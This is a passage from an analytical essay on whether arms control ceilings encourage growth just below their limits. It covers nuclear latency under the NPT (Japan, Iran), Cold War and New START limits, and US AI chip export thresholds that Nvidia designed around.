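| 0.7% (natural) | 6,060 kg | 0% | 5,360 | 391 |
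| 4% | 673 kg | 66% | 1,810 | 132 |
| 20% | 126 kg | 90% | 510 | 37 |
| 60% | 42 kg | 98% | 130 | 9 |
| 90% | 28 kg | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The ratio of the two uranium isotopes explains these shares. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of the heavier isotope, uranium-238, for every atom of uranium-235. Enrichment to 4 percent lowers that number to 24, so the plant has already removed most of the uranium-238 it needs to remove. At 20 percent the number is four, and at 60 percent it is less than one.

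The exact figures depend on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in the waste. If the waste contained 0.2 percent, the share at 4 percent enrichment would be 68 percent instead of 66. A country in a hurry would waste more uranium to finish sooner. It would also need time to rearrange its centrifuges, which the table doesn't include.

A country that wants to make its own fuel for even one large power reactor has a civilian reason to build far more enrichment capacity than a first bomb requires. Such a reactor uses roughly 25 tons of 4 percent enriched uranium a year, which takes about 132,000 separative work units (SWU) to produce. The same capacity could turn natural uranium into enough 90 percent enriched uranium for about 25 bombs a year.

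To make a weapon, the country would still have to turn the uranium into metal, shape it and surround it with explosives that compress it evenly. Article II clearly prohibits the last of these steps, but the work needs much smaller buildings than enrichment and is harder to detect.

### Japan's plutonium

Japan has both routes to a bomb, enriched uranium and plutonium, under inspection. It enriches uranium at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, and its power companies have had used fuel reprocessed for decades, mostly in Britain and France. At the end of 2024 Japan owned about 44 tons of separated plutonium, about 8.6 tons of it in Japan. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms could be enough for one bomb, so the plutonium in Japan alone could be enough for more than a thousand bombs.

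According to the *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Two*, recovered plutonium can fuel reactors or, if its mix of isotopes is suitable, make weapons. Plutonium from ordinary power reactors contains more of the isotopes that release stray neutrons and heat, which makes a reliable weapon harder to design, but American weapons scientists have long said it is still possible.

A 1969 Foreign Ministry planning paper is the best evidence that some Japanese officials wanted to keep a nuclear option. It advised that Japan should not have nuclear weapons for the time being but should keep the economic and technical potential to make them, whether or not it joined the NPT. Japan signed the treaty in 1970 and ratified it in 1976. In 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, later prime minister, argued publicly that nuclear power plants gave the country a latent deterrent.

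Japan had other motives at least as strong as hedging. It imports nearly all its fuel, and in the 1970s planners in many countries expected uranium to run short and plutonium-fueled reactors to replace ordinary ones. Those reactors mostly failed, which left Japan with plutonium that it uses only slowly. If Japan had wanted the plutonium only as a hedge, it would hardly have needed 44 tons or stored four-fifths of it in Europe.

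Inspectors monitor Japanese plants intensively, but they can't measure plutonium exactly. The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, whose operator has postponed its completion more than two dozen times, could separate about 8 tons of plutonium a year. If inspectors' measurements were uncertain by 1 percent, the uncertainty would amount to 80 kilograms a year, enough for ten bombs. Accounting alone can't rule out the removal of that much plutonium, though cameras, seals and resident inspectors reduce the risk that anyone could remove it unseen.

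Agreements other than the NPT have kept South Korea from building enrichment or reprocessing plants. In 1992 it agreed with North Korea that neither would have such plants, and its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States requires American consent for either activity. North Korea later built both, and many South Koreans now see the restriction as unfair. In November 2025 the United States said it would support a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for civilian use. Supporters mostly talk about fuel supply, but polls regularly find that about 70 percent of South Koreans want their own bomb, so the civilian argument is bound to attract suspicion.

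### Iran from 3.67 to 60 percent

Iran joined the NPT in 1970 and has long defended its enrichment program as a right under Article IV. In 2002 an opposition group exposed facilities that Iran had not declared. In 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, and it later imposed sanctions, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts.

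The deal that Iran reached with six powers on 14 July 2015 replaced this order with numerical limits. For 15 years Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. Those 300 kilograms contain 202.8 kilograms of uranium. By the method used above, a bomb would need about 740 kilograms of uranium at 3.67 percent, so Iran could keep little more than a quarter of the starting material for one bomb. It had to ship out or dilute nearly all its enriched uranium to get below the ceiling.

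The deal therefore left Iran no room to add uranium. But it legitimized enrichment by suspending the resolutions that had demanded a halt and setting how much Iran could do. It also allowed some research on faster centrifuges, much as a limit on AI capabilities might let developers accumulate progress while staying under it. When Iran later abandoned the limits, it already had better machines to install. However, Iran had been working on them before 2015, so the deal slowed this research rather than starting it.

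President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, while Iran was still complying. Iran began exceeding the limits in July 2019 and started enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) estimates what Iran had on 13 June 2025.

| Enrichment | Uranium in gas form |
|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
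| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg |

The total, including 834.4 kilograms in other forms, was 9,874.9 kilograms, nearly 49 times the 2015 ceiling. At 42 kilograms per bomb, the 60 percent uranium alone would have been enough for about ten bombs, which matches the estimate the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, gave the Associated Press. Iran is the only NPT member without nuclear weapons to have enriched uranium to this level, and it has no obvious civilian need for so much of it. But the treaty sets no maximum enrichment level. Under Foster's test, the stockpile would be illegal only if the facts showed that it was meant for a weapon or if Iran kept it from inspectors.

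On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. (The Arms Control Association misdates this finding to June 2026.) The board did not accuse Iran of manufacturing a bomb. A failure to cooperate is much easier to establish than a forbidden purpose, since the agency only has to show that a country did not provide the answers or access it owed.

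Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes wrecked Iran's known enrichment plants, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judged that Iran's most sensitive uranium, the stockpile enriched to 60 percent, had probably survived. Iranian officials said enrichment had stopped.

### What inspectors knew in late 2026

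The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement signed in Cairo that September would have brought them back, but Iran ended it in November after the agency's board passed another resolution. The Security Council's old resolutions had meanwhile come back into force, and they again require Iran to suspend all enrichment.

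In February 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic around the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its 20 and 60 percent enriched uranium. The agency asked for access, and Iran replied that attacks and threats had made normal inspection "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February. An interim agreement between the United States and Iran in June raised hopes of inspections, but the two countries immediately disagreed about when inspections would start, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

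On 9 September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) reported that the vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against. Russia and China can veto any new Security Council measures. In the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany called the referral a mandatory step that the board had already put off for more than a year.

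The agency's report of 13 November found little change. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power reactor in September but had not returned to any of the bombed sites. Liechtenstein (2026), in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, writes that Iran "maintains" a stockpile of 440.9 kilograms, but no one outside Iran can know whether it is still that size. The figure is the estimate for June 2025, and the IAEA has since said it cannot give the stockpile's current size, composition or location.

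Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the first attack. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began.

Article X lets a member leave the treaty on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that Iranian members of parliament were debating withdrawal in November. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reported that the head of the parliament's national security committee, Ebrahim Azizi, said it was ready to pass an exit law quickly once the leadership decided. Iran officially still promises to resume inspections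 when conditions allow.

### What latency gains a country

Levite (2003), in *Never Say Never Again*, gave hedging its standard definition: a national strategy of keeping, or appearing to keep, the option of building nuclear weapons within weeks to a few years. He counted nearly twenty countries that had started toward a bomb and turned back. Hedging helped explain these reversals, because a government could give up a weapons program more easily if it kept the means to restart it. Japan was his leading example of hedging. His evidence was historical, and he acknowledged that hedging is hard to tell from an ordinary civilian program.

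In *Almost Nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) measured capability instead of intention. Their dataset lists about 250 enrichment and reprocessing facilities, from laboratories to industrial plants, in 32 countries between 1939 and 2012. In an initial statistical test, countries with such facilities were less likely to become targets in militarized disputes. This is suggestive, but these countries also tend to be rich, well armed or allied with a great power, and statistical controls can only partly account for this. Israel's attacks on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 also show that a country may become a target before it has much latency.

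In *Leveraging Latency*, Volpe (2023) compared bargaining by Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran and found that more capability does not always bring more leverage. A country with too little cannot credibly threaten to build a bomb, and one with too much cannot credibly promise to stop. A country's bargaining position is best around the point when it is acquiring the ability to produce bomb material. Iran fits this pattern fairly well. It obtained a major agreement in 2015, but by 2025 it had done 98 percent of the enrichment work on enough uranium for ten bombs, which made any promise of restraint much harder to believe. However, four cases can't establish the rule, and American politics also changed between 2015 and 2025.

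Narang (2022), in *Seeking the Bomb*, treats hedging as one of four ways to pursue nuclear weapons, along with racing openly, hiding, and sheltering behind a powerful patron. He divides hedgers into three groups: countries with little more than technical potential, countries such as Japan that keep the option in case an ally abandons them, and countries that prepare seriously but stop short of a final decision. India was in the last group for years before it built an arsenal. Levite's hedgers are mostly countries backing away from a weapons program, while some of Narang's are moving toward one, though their enrichment plants might look the same from outside.

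Fuhrmann and Tkach's dataset covers 32 countries that developed the technology. They include all ten that have built nuclear weapons, counting South Africa, which gave them up. The other 22 never built one. Some of those 22 had only a laboratory, so the proportion that built weapons understates the risk from countries with industrial plants.

### Whether the treaty legitimized latency

Governments have used Article IV to defend sensitive nuclear plants. In 1977 the Carter administration tried to stop Japan from opening its first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, and Japanese officials invoked the treaty. The plant opened that year under a compromise. Iran has made the same argument about enrichment for two decades. In 2010 the treaty's members jointly declared that they should respect each country's decisions on its fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing.

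This meets the test for legitimation, at least for the technology. No clause endorses keeping the option to build a bomb, and governments that invoke Article IV nearly always deny wanting that option. The treaty's vague wording makes this easy to deny. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) criticizes the negotiators for recognizing a right but leaving it largely undefined on producing fuel for nuclear explosives, and for making withdrawal relatively easy. It also credits the treaty with helping to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

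The evidence that the treaty caused latency is much weaker. The United States began promoting civilian nuclear technology abroad in 1953, fifteen years before the NPT, and the IAEA dates from 1957. Japan's 1969 paper recommended keeping the potential for a bomb regardless of the treaty. Without Article IV, countries like Japan and West Germany might also have refused to sign, much as the Joint Chiefs might have blocked the 1963 test ban without its exemption for underground tests. They would then have been free to build the same plants without inspectors, and to build bombs.

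President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) calls it debatable how much credit the treaty deserves, since alliances, cost and domestic politics also held countries back. But India, Pakistan and Israel built theirs without ever joining the treaty, and South Africa built its bombs before joining. North Korea is the only country that joined, left and built a weapon. It announced its withdrawal in January 2003, after expelling the inspectors, and tested a device in 2006.

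Inspection is the main practical difference between latency inside the treaty and latency outside it. Until June 2025 the IAEA could report Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent to the nearest tenth of a kilogram, and it had directly verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms. No one had comparable figures for the early Israeli or Pakistani programs. But the agency's guidelines call for checking such material once a month, and the hypothetical plant in the table could enrich enough of it for a bomb in nine days. Starting from 4 percent uranium, the plant would need more than four months, so inspectors would have several chances to notice. A treaty that capped enrichment at 5 percent would have preserved most of that warning time and still allowed fuel for nearly all of today's power reactors.

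## Did the ceilings cause the growth?

Weapons or the capacity to make them grew after every agreement in the table below, though in several cases the growth had started before the signing. The last column gives the clearest example of someone using each agreement to justify such weapons or capacity.

| Agreement | What it limited | Headroom at signature | What it left free | What grew | Use as a justification |
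|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | Battleships, carriers, size of cruisers; from 1930, number of cruisers | Almost none in battleships, over 120,000 tons in American carriers | Number of cruisers until 1930 | 10,000-ton cruisers, carriers | Congress set the fleet's size at the treaty limits in 1934 |
| Anglo-German agreement, 1935 | Total German tonnage | About 312,000 tons | Little | German fleet, slowly | Britain accepted submarines that Versailles had banned |
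| Test ban, 1963 | Where countries could test | None | Underground tests | Soviet underground tests | Kennedy promised senators vigorous underground testing |
| NPT, 1968 | Nuclear weapons in most countries | None | Enrichment, reprocessing | Nuclear latency | Japan and Iran invoked Article IV |
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers | None on land, some at sea | Warheads, bombers | Warheads | Briefing notes urged Congress to fund new weapons |
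| Threshold treaty, 1974 | Yield of tests | None | Number of tests | Tests just under 150 kilotons | A White House spokesman cited existing treaties in 1987 |
| Vladivostok and SALT II, 1974–79 | Launchers, bombers, MIRVed missiles | Nearly all 1,320 MIRVed missiles for the Soviet Union | Total warheads | Warheads | Ford claimed an obligation to stay up to the ceiling |
| Missile export rules, 1987 | Exports above a threshold | Not applicable | Shorter-range exports, own forces | Export models listed at 280–290 km | China and Libya used the threshold to define what they gave up |

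### Which effects have good evidence

Legitimation is the best documented of the four effects, because much of it happens in public. A law, a letter to senators and a presidential press conference each cited an agreement as a reason to build or test weapons. In a July 1970 letter quoted by Kieninger, Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard told Kissinger that "it will be easier for us to defend our MIRV before Congress" if the Soviet Union had missile defenses around its capital. Packard saw that letting Moscow keep some defenses would help justify an American weapon built to overwhelm them. But the MIRV program was already more than five years old, so his letter is poor evidence that the weapon depended on any agreement.

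There is also good evidence of designing to the limit, because it produces clusters of weapons and tests just inside a threshold. The strongest cases are the treaty cruisers and the German *Deutschland* class, followed by the American tests bunched under 150 kilotons. The evidence from export missiles is less certain, since a seller can understate a missile's range without changing the missile.

It is harder to judge whether room below a ceiling caused growth. The United States built every large cruiser the London treaty allowed it, and the Soviet Union came within two launchers of its limit on land-based MIRVed missiles. But a country that stops at a ceiling may have been held back by it. American carriers in 1922 are probably the best case of a ceiling causing growth, because that year's treaty made two hulls available for conversion as well as leaving room for carriers under the limit.

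The evidence for diversion is strong only for Soviet nuclear testing, which moved underground after 1963. For American warheads after 1972, the only evidence is the timing, and even that fits badly, because the program was approved in 1965. The case for Soviet warheads is somewhat stronger, but it assumes that Moscow would otherwise have built more silos. Several NPT members became more capable of building nuclear weapons after they joined, but they had other reasons to want the plants that gave them this capability, so timing is also almost all the evidence for diversion in their case.

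### Limits that held down what they covered

On the day they signed the 1972 launcher freeze, Nixon and Brezhnev also signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defenses against long-range missiles. As Garthoff explains in *SALT Treaties*, the treaty allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptor launchers at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The treaty also banned mobile, sea-based, air-based and space-based defenses, so neither side could get around the limit by putting interceptors on ships.

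The two countries responded to this ceiling in opposite ways. The Soviet Union had 64 launchers around Moscow in 1972 and eventually increased the number to the permitted 100. The United States completed a site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but mothballed it in 1975 as too expensive, which left it with no working launchers.

American demand for missile defenses had been weak from the start. Nixon's original plan called for twelve sites and several hundred interceptors, but in August 1969 it survived in the Senate only because the vice president broke a tie. Garthoff writes that doubts on both sides about whether missile defenses were worth their cost made the treaty easier to reach.

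The treaty did not restrain the offensive missiles it left out, although many people had hoped it would. According to Kieninger, Nixon and his advisers understood that a ban on defenses would lead almost automatically to a ban on MIRVs, since a major reason for having MIRVs was to overwhelm defenses. The treaty largely removed that reason, but the United States kept deploying them.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 set a limit of zero for land-based intermediate-range missiles. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846, for a total of 2,692. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. The Kremlin denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that debris photographed in Ukraine in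 early 2026 confirmed that Russia has used the missile there. The ban eliminated this class of weapons for more than two decades, but it failed after Russia became interested in them again.

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, when each had roughly 10,000 warheads. Because it counted warheads, it closed the gap that SALT had left for MIRVs. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) credits arms control with allowing the enormous reductions that followed. But the Soviet Union collapsed five months after the signing, and Russia could not have afforded the old arsenal with or without the treaty.

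The size of the later Russian force suggests that money mattered more than the treaty. Before a new treaty replaced START I, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists expected Russia to fall well below 500 missiles and bombers within five years, less than a third of what START I permitted. He also noted that Russia was putting more warheads on each missile to keep some parity with the United States. Russia was doing this while hundreds of launchers below its ceiling, although critics of SALT had blamed the practice on a launcher ceiling.

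### New START and two different responses

New START, which took effect on 5 February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2024), in *United States nuclear weapons, 2024*, calculate the American cuts from the figures the two governments exchanged. The table gives those figures, including the last available for each country.

| | Limit | US, 2011 | US, 2023 | Russia, 2011 | Russia, 2022 |
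|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,419 | 1,537 | 1,549 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 662 | 521 | 540 |
| All launchers and bombers | 800 | 1,124 | 800 | 865 | 759 |

The ceiling clearly affected US forces. In 2010 the Pentagon announced a planned force of up to 420 land-based missiles, 240 submarine missiles and 60 bombers. Lewis (2010), in *Is 720 the new 700?*, pointed out that this could total as many as 720, which was 20 more than New START allowed. The government later cut the number of land-based missiles to 400, which brought the total to exactly 700. Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe, who runs the navy's missile programs, told the Senate that each Ohio-class submarine has 20 working missile tubes "in accordance with the New START Treaty". The submarines were built with 24, so the navy had closed 56 tubes on its 14 boats.

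Russia's deployed missiles and bombers are the clearest evidence against the idea that countries always build up to a ceiling. Russia joined the treaty with room for 179 more of them and added a net 19 over eleven years. It used nearly all of its allowance for warheads, but it had started only 13 below that limit.

The treaty also left two large gaps that neither side exploited much. One was that it counted each bomber as carrying one warhead, however many it could hold. The United States could therefore have loaded hundreds more weapons without exceeding the limit, but it had taken nuclear weapons off its bombers in 1992 and kept them in storage.

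The second gap was shorter-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not limit. Five years ago US Strategic Command predicted a significant increase in the Russian stockpile of these weapons. Such an increase would have been good evidence of diversion, but Kristensen and his colleagues find that it has not happened. American estimates of the stockpile have fallen from 2,000–4,000 warheads about fifteen years ago to no more than 2,000 today.

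### What happened when limits ended

Another test is whether a government builds more of the limited weapon after a ceiling ends, as we would expect if the ceiling had been holding it back.

After leaving the ABM Treaty in 2002, the United States deployed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California over the next fifteen years. That was fewer than the 100 launchers the treaty allowed, though the treaty would have banned a defense of the whole country. The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019, and sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of the banned range. In 2024 it sent launchers for such missiles to the Philippines. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that Russia has since deployed a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, to Belarus. So the INF limit had probably been restraining both sides, although Russia seems to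 have broken it first.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates how much the United States and Russia could each then add to their deployed forces.

| Force | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 more warheads, taking years | About 400 more |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 more in practice, 800–900 at most | 200–300 more |
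| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons available | Hundreds of weapons available |

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but did not accept the offer. After the treaty expired, an American official rejected the offer and called New START a "bad deal". Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* notes that Russia said it would observe the limits as long as the United States did.

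Russia does not appear to have built up so far. Kristensen and his colleagues put its deployed strategic warheads at about 1,796 in March 2026, but the treaty would not have counted some 200 of these, stored at bomber bases, as deployed. The other 1,596 are on missiles. That is slightly over the old limit of 1,550, but the difference is small enough to be an error in the estimate. In any case, the State Department thought Russia might have gone a little over the limit at times in 2024, while the treaty was still in force.

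The American position is similar. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* that about 1,770 American warheads were deployed in February. Congress had set aside $62 million to reopen submarine tubes after 1 March 2026. But in March, Defense One's *More Columbia-class submarines?* (2026) quoted the head of Strategic Command as still counting 20 tubes on each boat, or 280 in total. The twelve submarines due to replace them will have only 192. One senator has suggested building sixteen, which would still give the navy fewer tubes than it had under New START. Wolfe (2026) says in *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* that the navy's next submarine warhead "will not increase the size of the deployed stockpile".

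Even Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, did not claim that the United States had added warheads. According to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti, he complained in July that Washington was ready to load stored warheads and convert some aircraft back to a nuclear role, but acknowledged that it was not yet talking about a direct increase. Converting the aircraft would be cheap, since the air force put the cost for some of its B-52s at $4.5 million (Albon 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*).

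China was never a party to New START, so its buildup is not evidence of what the ceiling restrained. Its stockpile grew from about 600 warheads in January 2025 to 620 a year later, before the treaty expired, and China now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. But this growth helped to end the treaty. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, quotes Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, who said that limits signed in 2010 were "no longer relevant" when another nuclear power was expanding its arsenal.

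There is still no replacement. In late September the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and agreed to discuss nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps toward limits (Arms Control Association, 2026, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*). That morning Trump told Fox News that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing to do".

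Ten months is too short to show how much New START had restrained either government. Loading more warheads takes many months for submarines and several years for land-based missiles. Bombers can be loaded in days or weeks, but the treaty hardly limited their weapons. The evidence so far suggests that neither government had a large buildup ready to start when the limits lapsed. A slower buildup remains possible, especially if Washington decides it needs more warheads to deter Russia and China together.

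Some of the growth now under discussion has little to do with the expiry of New START. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) concerns shorter-range weapons, which the treaty never limited. Cirincione (2026), in *Pentagon's secret plan*, fears that a classified review will revive battlefield nuclear weapons, though he infers this from officials' comments. The United States could have built all of these weapons under the treaty.

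### Four explanations

If Downs, Rocke and Barsoom are right that states mostly agree to do what they already intended, most of the growth below a ceiling would have happened anyway. The SALT launcher freeze and the Vladivostok limit on MIRVed missiles fit this view, since both matched existing American plans.

The argument that ceilings record existing plans applies to reductions too, though people who use it tend to forget this. A low ceiling may record a plan to cut, as START I seems largely to have done on the Russian side. The argument is less convincing for the 56 closed tubes on American submarines, because the navy gave the treaty as the reason for closing them. It also doesn't easily explain the battleship *Washington*, which the United States sank after having launched it.

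Another explanation is that governments use limits to steer competition toward their own strengths. The historian John Maurer argues in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) that Nixon and Kissinger used SALT to slow the Soviet Union in missile numbers, where it was gaining, and kept the technological competition open because they expected to win it. Kissinger said almost exactly this to senators in June 1972. Moscow made the same kind of calculation from the weaker side. According to Kieninger, in 1964 it rejected an American freeze proposal that would have preserved American superiority.

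Steering also helps to explain the 1963 test ban and the interwar cruiser disputes. The Joint Chiefs believed that underground tests could protect the American lead, and each navy wanted cruiser rules that suited its own geography. But steering explains governments' hopes better than the results. The Soviet Union, for example, began deploying its own MIRVs within three years of SALT I. The ABM Treaty is also hard to explain this way, because the United States gave up a technological competition in which it had reason to expect an advantage.

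In *The Bargaining Chip and SALT* (1977), Robert Bresler and Robert Gray argued that weapons governments buy in order to trade away tend to outlive the bargain, because by then they have gained supporters. In a closely related pattern, a president promises new weapons to win consent for a limit. Kennedy's assurances on testing are the best example, followed closely by the Trident and B-1 requests of 1972.

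The same thing happened with New START, a treaty that reduced forces. While seeking Senate approval for it, President Obama promised more than $80 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain nuclear warheads. The Senate approved the treaty in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26. So the spending needed to win domestic approval for an agreement does not depend on how much room it leaves for a buildup, and a strict limit may even require more.

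Some bargaining chips do get traded. Nixon gave up most of his planned missile defenses in 1972, and Reagan later gave up the missiles that the United States had begun sending to Europe in 1983. Both programs faced strong opposition at home or among allies, whereas MIRVs were popular with the military and needed no new silos. Bresler and Gray's argument therefore seems to hold mainly for weapons that someone powerful wants to keep.

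In *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (1985), the economist Thomas Schelling blamed negotiators for turning their attention after 1972 from the character of weapons to their numbers. In such talks, a missile that invites attack counts the same as one that can survive it. This criticism fits Vladivostok well, where the United States insisted on an equal number that it had no military need to reach. It also helps explain why SALT I counted launchers, which satellites could photograph.

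The 1974 threshold treaty doesn't fit Schelling's view, because it limited a quantity that neither side could measure well at a distance. New START doesn't fit for a different reason. Its rule for counting bombers was easy to apply and plainly unrealistic, yet neither side used the freedom it gave. The preference for limiting what is easy to count explains where many gaps appear, but governments use a gap only if they want what it allows.

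### What separates the two groups

Some limits shifted growth to weapons they didn't cover or left room for growth below the ceiling, while others held down the weapons they covered without much growth elsewhere. Three conditions might explain the difference.

| Limit | Below existing forces? | Main substitutes covered? | Demand for the limited weapon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Yes, mostly | No | Strong but costly | Fewer battleships, more cruisers |
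| Open-air tests, 1963 | Yes, zero | No | Strong | Tests moved underground |
| Launchers, 1972 | No | No | Strong in the Soviet Union, weak in the United States | More warheads |
| Missile defenses, 1972 | No, but below American plans | Other defenses yes, MIRVs no | Weak in the United States, modest in the Soviet Union | US none, Soviet Union 100 |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Yes, zero | No | Falling, then rising | None for years, then breach and collapse |
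| START I, 1991 | Yes | Mostly | Falling | Large cuts |
| New START, 2010 | Yes for the United States | Partly | Low | Cuts or little change |

A limit set below existing forces leaves no room to build up to it, and it usually reduces what it covers. The 1922 and 1963 agreements set limits of this kind, but both led to growth in something they did not cover.

Whether an agreement also limited the nearest substitutes for what it restricted somewhat better explains why some agreements were followed by buildups and others were not. Navies could turn to cruisers, testers could go underground and missile forces could add warheads because their agreements left those options open. START I, by contrast, counted warheads, and the ABM Treaty closed off most other kinds of missile defense. But the INF Treaty didn't cover missiles on ships and aircraft, New START didn't cover shorter-range weapons, and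 neither omission was followed by the surge that this explanation would predict.

Demand for the weapon accounts for more of the cases. It is also the only one of the three explanations that can show why two countries under the same treaty behaved differently. The Soviet Union built missile defenses up to its limit, while the United States abandoned its own. Under New START, the United States kept its launchers close to the limits, while Russia stayed far below them.

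Anyone can say after the fact that a country built a weapon because it wanted it, so an explanation based on demand needs evidence from before the result, such as the tied Senate vote on missile defense in 1969 or Russia's shrinking missile force before New START. The table also has few cases, and START I and New START both followed the end of the Cold War, when demand fell for many weapons, including some that no treaty limited. It would therefore be unwise to credit the two treaties' success mainly to better drafting.

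## Chips and models built under computing thresholds

Governments already apply numerical thresholds to AI. The United States restricts exports of chips above certain speeds, while the European Union and California impose duties on developers who use more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train a model. These rules differ from arms control agreements because a single government or bloc writes each one and can change it without a rival's consent. But companies have designed chips to stay within the export thresholds, and AI models are becoming more capable without using more operations.

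### Nvidia's chips for China

Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, so training speed depends on how fast the chips exchange data as well as how fast each one computes. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) set thresholds for both speeds to restrict chip sales to China, citing uses in weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance. Sellers needed a license for chips that met the thresholds, and the bureau would review most applications with a presumption of denial, much as the missile regime's members do for Category I exports.

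A chip needed a license only if it reached both of two thresholds. One was a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips, according to the law firm Covington (2022). The other was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The A100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, scored 4,992 and transferred data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so officials seem to have set the thresholds around it.

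Nvidia had already told CNBC in the late summer of 2022, when Washington first restricted the A100 and the newer H100, that it was working to supply Chinese customers with "alternative products". The hardware site Gamers Nexus reproduced the statement. Because a chip needed a license only if it reached both thresholds, Nvidia could avoid the requirement by lowering the transfer rate. It sold China the A800 in place of the A100 and the H800 in place of the H100.

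| Chip | Processing score | Transfer rate (GB per second) | Memory speed (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |

The A800's transfer rate was a third lower than the A100's, and the H800's was less than half the H100's, but both chips kept the full processing power of the originals. Slower links make it harder to train one model on many chips, though engineers can partly compensate with better software. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

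The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the thresholds in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, the bureau wanted to cover chips below the old thresholds that were "still useful for training advanced AI". The new rule ignored transfer rates. It added performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, so that a seller could not escape the controls by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones.

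| Processing score | Performance density at which the 2023 rule applies |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more |

Nvidia then reconfigured the H100 for China as the H20, as Mobile World Live reported. The H20's score of 2,368 is 1.3 percent below the threshold of 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 is 9 percent below the threshold of 3.2. It has 15 percent of the H100's processing power, but Nvidia restored the full transfer rate, which the rule no longer counted, and fitted faster memory. The H20 is as clear a case of designing to the limit as the *Deutschland* class.

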